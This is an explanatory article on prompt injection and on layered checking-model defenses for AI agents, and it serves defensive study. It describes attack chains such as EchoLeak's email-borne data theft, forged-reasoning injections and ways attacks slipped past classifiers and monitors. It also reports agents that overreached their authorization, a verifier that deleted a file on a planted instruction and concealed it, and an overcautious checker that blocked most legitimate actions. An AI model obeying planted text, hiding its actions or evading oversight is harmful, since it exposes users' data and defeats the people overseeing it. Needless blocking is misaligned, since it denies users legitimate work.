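# Security of tiered AI agent architectures against prompt injection

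## What are prompt injection and a tiered agent architecture?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting it one piece at a time. An attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model acts on it as though the user or developer had written it. The name dates from 2022, when the typical target was a chatbot and the typical result was an odd reply. Language models now also read mail, edit files and make payments, so the same weakness can lead to stolen data or money. Nobody has fixed it, and in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

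A tiered agent architecture is one proposed defense against prompt injection. It places levels above the model that does the work. These levels check or restrict what the model does, and the top level is often a person.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a five-step cycle. The system receives a goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts by invoking tools or other agents, observes the results and updates its plan, and repeats the process until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Under the paper's definition, human oversight is also far less frequent than the system's actions.

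The model acts on the mailbox only by writing tool calls. A tool call is a request that names a tool and gives the details to use with it, such as a recipient and a file to attach. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input text, which the model reads again in full before writing its next request. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions, so an email that the agent read on Monday can shape a tool call on Thursday. This memory is central to the threats that *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) catalogues.

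The model therefore receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the emails and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text. Developers insert markers that label each stretch by its source, and they train models to treat text labelled as tool output as information and never as a command, but the markers are part of the same stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the typed text as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent, because inside them "there is only ever 'next token'", and he thinks it very possible that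 prompt injection will never be fully cured in the way SQL injection can be. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise rates delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how role labels affect a model's internal activity. They trained simple classifiers on that activity, using identical passages wrapped in different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Then they gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a conversation in which every part was labeled "user". Style outweighed the label in passages written like the model's own reasoning, which the classifiers rated 85% likely to be reasoning and 2% likely to be user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak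 data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers found the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% of the time where they found the most. This is a correlation, but a rewording experiment supports a causal reading. When the team kept the argument of forged reasoning but removed its characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A newer model may distinguish the sources better, but it still receives the labels and the text through the same channel.

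### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user attacks an application by typing text meant to make it ignore its developer's rules. Indirect prompt injection is an attack on the user by someone who plants instructions in content that the application will later read, such as a web page or an email. This attacker needs no access to the application.

Indirect prompt injection goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), which demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications built on GPT-4. Planted text could steal data and determine which outside services an application called. The paper compares a model processing retrieved text to a computer running arbitrary code, since whoever supplies the input can steer the machine in both cases. David C gives the example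 of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it.

An agent that reads email has to process text from strangers, so the developer cannot simply keep that text out. The attack also takes little effort to scale, since one poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

### Attack chains

A planted instruction that the model follows is often only the beginning. An attack chain is a series of steps from the first planted text to the harm, and it often passes through several components. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, adapt an established way of analysing network intrusions to language models. They use "promptware" for input that makes an application's model behave like malware, and they divide its course into seven stages:

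1. Initial access: the planted text enters what the model reads.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past its safety training or its developer's rules, which is otherwise known as jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked model surveys the files, tools and data within its reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions lodge in the agent's memory or in stored documents and come back in later sessions.
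5. Command and control: the model repeatedly fetches fresh instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the instructions spread to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the harm itself, such as data theft, a fraudulent payment or the running of the attacker's code.

Attackers can skip or merge stages. Reconnaissance is optional when the attacker already knows the target, whereas command and control depends on persistence.

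Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to thirty-six studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report that at least twenty-one crossed four or more stages, though their breakdown by period adds up to twenty-two: none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the twelve from 2024, and fifteen of the twenty-one from 2025 onward. No case crossed more than five stages. These were prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the count shows that long chains work against real products but is weak evidence of how common they are among attacks in general.

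EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the four-stage cases. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the mail and files they can open, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot disclose internal data (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions hidden in the email, and wrote an answer that sent the data out as soon as it was displayed.

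The attack bypassed several Microsoft protections. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the email read like normal business correspondence. A filter removed outbound links from answers but missed some forms of link. A browser rule limited which sites the page could contact, but a Microsoft service on the permitted list could relay the request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

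Brodt and colleagues conclude that defenders should assume attackers will gain initial access and concentrate on stopping the attack from progressing afterwards. But their review of published defences found many aimed at the first two stages of an attack, three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

### The reference system

A tiered architecture is an agent system in which higher levels check or restrict lower ones. A simple office assistant with three tiers is a representative example.

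At the bottom, a worker agent reads a user's email and proposes actions, such as sending a reply, forwarding a file or paying an invoice, but cannot carry them out. In the middle, a checking model (a model that judges another model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions) compares each proposal with what the user asked for and approves it, blocks it or refers it upwards. At the top, a person reviews the proposals that the checking model refers and all consequential ones, here payments, deletions and anything that leaves the organisation. The surrounding software executes only proposals that have the required approvals. Without the two upper tiers, the system would be an autonomous agent, one whose actions run without review by a person or a separate checker.

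Suppose an outsider's email contains planted text, and the worker follows it and proposes forwarding the quarterly accounts to an unfamiliar address. The tiers act only after the worker makes this proposal, so they don't prevent the injection, but the attacker still needs the checking model to pass the proposal and the person to approve it. Either check can fail, because the checking model is itself a language model and the person may be busy.

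*ClawGuard* (2026), a framework for agents that use tools, has nearly this architecture, but uses a set of rules instead of a checking model. When the rules don't settle whether to allow a tool call, the call joins a queue and the agent pauses for the user's decision. The software blocks the call if the user rejects it or doesn't answer within a time limit. Blocking unanswered calls favours security over completing the task.

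What the designer counts as an action matters as much as the number of tiers. In EchoLeak, data leaked when Copilot displayed an answer, so a system that reviewed only tool calls such as sending email or making payments would have had nothing to review. Similarly, if the worker can save notes to memory without review, planted instructions can persist there. Chu makes the general point that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack that goes through another. To cover these cases, the reference system must treat changes to memory and answers that can trigger outside requests as proposals.

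### Three arrangements that share the name

Writers on agent security apply "tier", "layer" and "hierarchy" to arrangements that have little in common.

The checking model can catch a proposal that no rule anticipated, such as a payment to a genuine supplier that the user never requested. But its verdict is a prediction that can change from one run to the next, and an attacker whose text reaches the checking model can try to influence it too.

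In a code-enforced tier, ordinary software applies the rules without depending on a model's judgement. For example, the software might let the worker write only to addresses in the company directory, and no wording in an email could change that rule. David C recommends putting more of the design effort into such safeguards than into keeping malicious text away from the model. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) argues from the same premise, that a prompt instruction to seek approval is only a request and enforcement has to come from outside the model. However, somebody must write the rules in advance, and a rule that permits an action also permits it to an attacker. EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft service, which the rule allowed as written.

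An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and delegates the parts to sub-agents. Delegation divides labour but is not in itself a check, although readers easily mistake a diagram of it for a chain of review. *Mozi* (2026), a system of agents for drug discovery, combines delegation with a separate limit enforced in code. A supervisor agent plans the work and delegates it to workers. In the mode meant for production, each worker can use only the tools that its role requires, while a debugging mode gives every worker the full set. The hierarchy is the same in both modes, and only the limit changes. The supervisor does evaluate each step, but only to check whether the work is complete.

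A hierarchy can let an attack spread from one agent to another. The orchestrator reads its sub-agents' reports, so a report from a hijacked sub-agent may carry the attacker's instructions to it. Adding an approval step between agents does not necessarily help. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* relays an industry warning that the division between requesting and approving breaks down when agents can route approvals through one another.

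### Attack success, utility and false alarms

Tests of these systems often measure three things. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate proposals that a check wrongly blocks or holds for review.

An attack success rate depends on both the system and the attack, so it means little without a description of each. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a secret file. The command alone worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% of the time on the other models. When the page also contained text imitating the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model. Testing only the plain command would have made most of these agents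 look nearly safe. More demanding studies therefore use adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it.

Reported attack success rates also depend on what counts as success. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) judges attacks by their effects in a working environment of 13 tasks and 12 tools, using a judge independent of every defence under test. A study that counted an attack as successful whenever the model wrote the harmful tool call would report a higher rate for the same system if a later tier stopped the call. Repeating tests also makes results more reliable, since a model can answer the same case differently each time. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* states that "a single run is not a measurement" and therefore tested three models on 150 cases, five times each.

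None of the three numbers is enough on its own. A system that refuses every proposal has an attack success rate of zero but completes nothing, while one that approves every proposal, including malicious ones, never raises a false alarm. Brodt and colleagues graded the published defences by their own judgement and found that every mechanism strong enough to count as prevention significantly reduced usability.

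A system can have high utility and many false alarms, or low utility and none. If the person releases each wrongly held email, every task still gets done, but the person is interrupted throughout the day. If a worker has no access to the payment tool, it never proposes a payment, so no check raises an alarm and the invoice goes unpaid.

The burden of false alarms also depends on the volume of traffic. Suppose the office assistant produces 1,000 legitimate proposals and one malicious one in a day, and the checking model refers the malicious proposal and 2% of the legitimate ones to the person. The person then receives 21 referrals, of which 20 are harmless. About 95% of the warnings are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 2%, and the system's safety depends on the person reading the referrals carefully enough to spot the malicious one.

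## How do tiers in which one model checks another work?

The office assistant's checking model examines proposals just before the software would carry them out. A checking model can also run earlier, on the content the agent is about to read or on its plan, or later, on its final answer.

### Where a checking model can sit

A checker on incoming content reads each web page, file or email before the agent does and estimates whether the text is an attempt to take control of the agent. Designs differ in how they handle flagged content. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, a coding agent, still receives the content, but with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier that runs alongside the planner of the agent in Google's Chrome browser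 and prevents actions based on a page it classifies as hostile. In *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second model rewrites flagged text to keep the facts and remove the commands. If the alarm is false, a warning does little harm, but it leaves the attacker's text in front of the agent when the attack is real. Rewriting removes that text but may also remove something the user needed.

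A plan checker reviews what the agent intends to do before it starts. In Chrome's design, a gate that reads no web content decides which sites are relevant to the user's task, and the agent cannot open a new site until the gate accepts it. In Claude Code, when the agent delegates work to a sub-agent, a checker reads the task description and can refuse the task. Anthropic put the check there because a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of a user's message, so every task looks authorised from inside the sub-agent. Approving a plan has limited value if the agent revises it after each observation, since the agent may read a hostile page and then follow a different plan from the one approved.

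When a model checks tool calls, it reviews each call the agent proposes and decides whether to allow or block it. Some designs add a third verdict for doubtful cases. After a refusal, the software usually tells the agent why and lets it try another way. If refusals accumulate, the software usually turns to the user. Allowing retries keeps a false alarm from ending the task, but it also gives a hijacked agent more attempts.

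A checker on the final output reads the answer before the user does and can release, edit or withhold it. In EchoLeak, the displayed answer itself leaked the data, so such a checker could have inspected it. An output checker can't stop emails or payments that the agent has already sent. Claude Code applies an output check to sub-agents. The checker reviews a sub-agent's actions before the orchestrator reads its report, but if it finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the top of the report.

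Some toolkits cover several of these positions. According to *guardscope* (2026), NeMo Guardrails moderates inputs and outputs and checks execution, while LlamaFirewall detects jailbreaks, compares the agent's behaviour with its stated goal, and scans the code the agent writes.

### A pipeline and a coordinator

*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) tests two designs, one that checks the output and one that checks the input. In the sequential pipeline, a guard model inspects the first model's answer for policy violations, signs of an attack and breaches of the required format. The guard can redact parts of the answer, and the user receives only the checked version. In the hierarchical design, a coordinator classifies the query first. It passes harmless queries to the answering model and responds to suspected attacks with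 a fixed refusal, so they never reach the answering model.

The researchers assembled 55 attacks in eight categories, including direct orders to ignore the rules, encoded commands and attempts to extract data. They ran them against two question-answering applications, one built on ChatGLM-6B and the other on Llama2-13B, both released in 2023. Without a defence, 15 of 50 attacks succeeded in the pipeline test and 10 of 50 in the coordinator test. With the defences on, none succeeded in either test.

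Each of the two multi-agent designs faced only 50 attacks with its defence active, drawn from a set of 15 cases. The paper's total of 400 attack instances also includes 200 runs without a defence, and half of both the defended and undefended runs belong to a third defence, a simple filter of fixed rules. Even if the 50 attacks on each design had been independent trials, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

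The rule filter also stopped every attack, but its patterns came from the attack set itself, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. All three designs scored perfectly, so the results give no reason to prefer one over another. Hossain and colleagues tested a fixed list of attacks and left adaptive attackers and indirect injection to later work. The models were old and weak, and neither application was an agent with a mailbox or a payment tool. Hossain and colleagues report that legitimate queries kept working but give no false-alarm rate.

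### From a quick judge to a causal check

Calling a model to examine every action is slow and costly, so some designs start with a cheap check and escalate only when necessary. SafeHarness, the system by Lin and colleagues, builds this into the software that runs the agent. It filters incoming content, restricts the available tools and saves checkpoints of the agent's files and memory. Between the agent's proposal and its execution, there are up to three checks:

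1. A rule engine gives the tool call a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool, its arguments and the file paths involved. Calls that score below 0.3 normally go ahead, and the software blocks those that score 0.7 or more.
2. A judge model examines the calls in between. It receives the call, some of the task's context and the agent's last few steps of reasoning, and answers "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe".
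3. If the answer is "uncertain", a second prompt asks whether the call arose from the user's wishes or from an injection.

If the third check finds an injection, the software blocks the call, restores the last checkpoint and takes away the agent's most destructive tools. Further detections remove network access, then the ability to run programs, then the ability to write, until the agent can only read. Five safe actions in a row restore one level of access. An "unsafe" verdict from the judge also lowers the agent's access but doesn't restore a checkpoint. Restoring a checkpoint can undo changes to files but not emails the agent has already sent.

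Findings from one layer also make another stricter. When the input filter marks content as untrusted, the next tool call goes to the judge even if its risk score is low. When more than 30% of the last 20 actions were violations, every call goes to the judge. An attack can therefore still attract closer scrutiny when each of its steps looks nearly harmless.

In SafeHarness's causal check, a model judges whether the agent would have made the same call without the suspect text. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation. A controlled test would be more rigorous because it would rerun the agent without that text and compare the calls.

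SafeHarness was tested on 200 tasks with simulated tools and five kinds of attack, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. In the simplest of three agent set-ups, with the model's extended reasoning turned off, it reduced the attack success rate from 49.2% to 26.4%. The share of tasks that received a meaningful response fell only slightly, from 95.3% to 94.3%. That share fell more, from 86.5% to 77.9%, in a set-up where a critic model already reviewed each action. Two lighter defences, one filtering inputs and outputs and one adding an audit of the agent's reasoning, reduced the attack success rate in the simplest set-up to only about 45%. Writing a safety policy into the agent's own prompt reduced it to 38.7%.

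These results are better evidence of general safety than of resistance to injection. The agent should refuse 63% of the tasks in the full benchmark. With no attack, the unprotected agent behaved unsafely in 47.7% of the tasks where it reached a safety decision, compared with 44.6% under indirect injection. SafeHarness lowered both figures by similar amounts, to 31.8% and 26.4%. Many of the attacks counted as successful may therefore not have caused the unsafe behaviour.

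GPT-4o-mini was both the judge inside SafeHarness and the main grader of the results, so if it failed to recognise a harmful action, both the defence and the evaluation could miss it. Lin and colleagues added rule-based cross-checks but accept that model judges may share blind spots. They did not test attackers who adapt to the system.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code can delete files, publish code and run commands on a developer's machine. In manual mode, it asks the user before most such actions. In auto mode, a checking model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides whether to approve them instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites tests in which auto mode blocked more dangerous commands than human reviewers did and let through fewer injections than an unguarded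 agent.

The classifier judges only some of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software first applies the user's rules, which settle some actions outright. With a few exceptions, it then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working directory. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. When auto mode starts, the software suspends very broad user rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

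The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees, real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data-theft attempts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
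|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only actions that the first stage flagged, and it can release them. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user said as permission for it.

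The classifier has two kinds of denial rule. A soft denial does not apply when the user has asked for that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. A hard denial applies whatever the user has said, and the built-in one covers sending private data to outside destinations. Both kinds are written as sentences that a model interprets, so even a hard denial works only if the model recognises that the rule applies. For actions that must never run, Anthropic directs administrators to a separate list that the software enforces before it consults the classifier.

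Users can also set limits in conversation, for instance by telling the agent not to publish anything yet, and the classifier then blocks actions that would break them. The classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation for every check, so a limit stops applying if the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message that set it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic's original design ended unattended runs at that point, since there may be nobody to ask. The current version still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working, so in these runs the thresholds no longer limit how often a hijacked agent can try. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the software blocks the action.

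### Apollo Research's test

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checking whether the classifier caught them. Three datasets of attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. The pilot also used existing benchmarks for monitoring systems, according to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). Because the harmful behaviour was inserted, the tests assume an agent that is already misbehaving and do not measure how often planted text would cause the misbehaviour.

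Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and what state its files are in. Apollo then tested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the shared and held-out sets together fell from 12% to 7%.

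The held-out result is stronger evidence than the combined figure, because the combined figure includes examples the developer had seen, and a developer can always fix failures on those. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. The 7% is also not an upper limit, because an attacker who could study the strengthened classifier might get more attacks through.

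### What to hide from a checker

Anthropic improved its classifier by giving it more context, but more context can also make a checker easier to attack. A checker that reads untrusted content may follow instructions planted there, just as the agent may. One that sees only the proposed action is harder to manipulate, but it may lack the facts it needs. Apollo Research also lists cost, delay and poorer performance on long inputs among the drawbacks of giving a monitor more to read.

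In Google's Chrome, a planning model reads web pages and proposes actions such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether each action serves the user's stated goal. Parker explains that the critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a page cannot poison it directly. He grants that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that its job is simpler because it only has to approve or reject. After a veto, the critic sends feedback to the planner, which revises its plan, and repeated failures can return control to the user. Eight months later, Berschadski (2026) describes the same restriction in *Future Mode Part 2*. Neither account gives a miss rate for the critic.

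The restriction doesn't cut off the attacker completely, because the planner writes its proposals after reading the page. An attacker who controls the planner can still partly influence what the critic receives. The lack of context matters most when an attack alters a detail of something the user did request. Suppose the user tells the office assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, and planted text makes the worker enter a different account number. The proposal still matches the request, so only a comparison with the supplier's records would reveal the change, and a checker that sees only the proposal cannot make that comparison.

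Claude Code's classifier has more context because it reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's earlier tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results because hostile text enters through them, and the agent's own prose because it could sway the classifier toward a bad decision. Often the classifier doesn't need either. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can determine from the user's messages that the user never asked for the transfer. But if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

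Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives a shortened transcript that includes tool outputs but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they thought most of the missed cases were not serious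 enough to block. Their red-teaming also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so their figures don't show which choice is safer.

A judge can also receive an intermediate amount of context. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which studies judges for agents that run security tests, compares five levels of context. The two narrowest contain no tool output that an attacker could control, and the widest contains everything a human grader saw.

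More context does not reliably help even when the problem is overreach rather than injection. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, had nine models judge the same 227 actions, 143 of which went beyond what the benchmark allowed. Given the user's request and the earlier tool calls, the models approved 58% of the forbidden actions. When they also saw tool outputs and details of the affected objects, they approved 59%, although false alarms fell from 25% to 16%.

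The missing information was mostly about the user's limits. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. When the researchers added a statement of what the agent was allowed to change, the miss rate fell to 9%, and adding tool outputs as well lowered it to 2%. The statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more exact than what most users would write.

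Replacing the checking model with a stronger one produced a misleading improvement. When Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 for Claude Code's checks, the number of forbidden actions missed fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no verdict. In a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

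A checker can get some useful context from sources other than the attacker's text. When a command could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code's own software first looks for such changes and gives the classifier the result. For the office assistant's invoice, ordinary software could likewise fetch the supplier's account number from the company's records and place it beside the number in the proposal.

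## Why do several checks together stop less than their separate scores suggest?

People usually justify putting several checks between a planted instruction and the harm by multiplying the checks' miss rates. Suppose an attack must get past three checks, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, so that an attack that gets past one check is no more or less likely to get past the others, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of attacks, or 0.1%.

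Now suppose that 5% of all attacks get past all three checks, and that the other misses are independent. Each check still misses 10% of attacks, so someone who tested the checks one at a time would see the same scores as before. Among the remaining 95% of attacks, each check misses about 5.3%, and all three together miss about 0.01%. The total is therefore about 5%, or fifty times the first answer. Adding a fourth check that missed the same 5% of attacks would leave the total at about 5%.

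Attackers can also try more than once. If each try succeeds 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With a success rate of 5%, 20 tries give about the same chance. An attacker can also spread the tries across victims. If they send one email to each of 1,000 companies, no company sees a repeated attempt.

Repeated attack attempts are not independent either, but their dependence helps the defender. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. An automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% after ten and more than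 99% after a hundred. Presumably some targets failed early and others resisted nearly every attempt. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk of a long campaign, although 63% is still a high failure rate.

### How much real checks overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks that examine the same input. If the checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

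p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When two checks each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% plus 9% times ρ, the correlation between their misses. With no correlation, both checks miss 1% of attacks. With a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 5.5%, and with a perfect correlation they both miss 10%, so the second check adds nothing. At any lower correlation, the second check still catches some of the attacks that the first one misses.

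*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks on proposed tool calls miss the same bad actions. The test set held 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of those two judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

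Yang also converts each combination into the number of independent layers that would perform equally well. When a referral to a person counts as a miss, any two judges performed as well as 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four performed as well as 1.65. The rules plus a single judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1 layers. Using judges from different vendors recovered little of the loss.

A check's own score was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

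Despite this result, a list of rules may not be a good second layer everywhere. The standard rules missed 53% of 87 bad actions from areas they did not target, such as cloud identity and databases. Even a fully independent check with that miss rate would let through about half of what its partner misses. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. The study also did not test an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

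Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a complete stack of seven safeguards against jailbreaking and compared the results with estimates based on the safeguards' separate scores. Wherever their measurements were precise enough to tell, the stack's actual attack success rate was higher than estimated. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimated 60%. They used two small, old models, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to current agents.

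### Why the misses coincide

One reason is that similarly trained checks can miss the same attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines four detectors of malicious prompts, three of which are small BERT-type language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. An attack that resembles none of the known ones is therefore new to all three. Human attackers got hundreds of injections past the detectors, and making the detectors sensitive enough to flag this kind of text would have caused significantly more false alarms.

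Checks can also fail together when they read the same hostile text. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked for Python advice from a web page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator gave the work to one sub-agent and the checking to another. The worker deleted the file and returned the advice. The verifier opened the page itself, confirmed that the title, headings and nine topics were right, and then carried out the planted instruction too. The final answer gave the user a summary but did not mention the missing file.

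Both sub-agents ran the same model, MiniMax-M2.5, and both could read the page and delete files. The case is harder to interpret because the benchmark secretly gave the attacker's goal to one of the four available sub-agents, and the published account of the run does not identify which. At least one of the two must have followed the page's instructions without being given that goal, but that one may have been the worker. The run still shows how a verifier with the same access as the worker can repeat the harm. Without a tool for deleting files, the verifier could have checked the headings and done no damage.

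A third reason is that some attacks are hard for any check to catch. In the invoice example, where planted text changes the account number, every checker that sees only the proposal will probably approve it, whichever company trained the checker. Yang tried to separate this shared difficulty from other causes and attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess overlap to it, depending on how difficulty was measured. That range is too wide to show which cause matters more. A developer can reduce the effects of similar training by choosing a different model, but in a hard case the checker usually needs more evidence.

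Different models can still help by making an orchestrator more likely to accept a correction. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, an orchestrator sometimes kept preferring the risky advice after receiving evidence against it. This happened in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from the same model family and in 3.3% when it came from another. These figures cover only responses to corrections, so they don't show that a checker from another family notices more attacks.

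### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger-scale evidence from a public competition. In it, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models acting as agents, and 8,648 succeeded. Each participant controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

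Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and Gemini in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were still finding attacks that worked when the competition closed.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the other models worked much less often on Opus 4.5, and none of those collected against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, succeeded. One attack template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

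This is a concern for designs that use a small model to check a strong agent. The checker matters most when an attack has already fooled the agent, and in the competition those attacks were the most likely to fool weaker models too. This evidence is limited because the competition tested whether models resist instructions, which is a different task from judging a proposal. A checker that never sees the attacker's text also avoids part of the problem.

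The transfer figures come from only 44 attacks, and participants could adapt an idea that worked on one model to others, which may have inflated transfer. They also had more information than most real attackers would, including the conversation so far and the exact tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Developers have since released newer models.

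### Checks that interfere with each other

A false alarm from any one check is enough to block a legitimate action, whereas an attack gets through only if every check misses it. Three independent checks, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, would together block 5.9% of legitimate actions. This calculation assumes that each check receives its input unchanged, which is often not the case.

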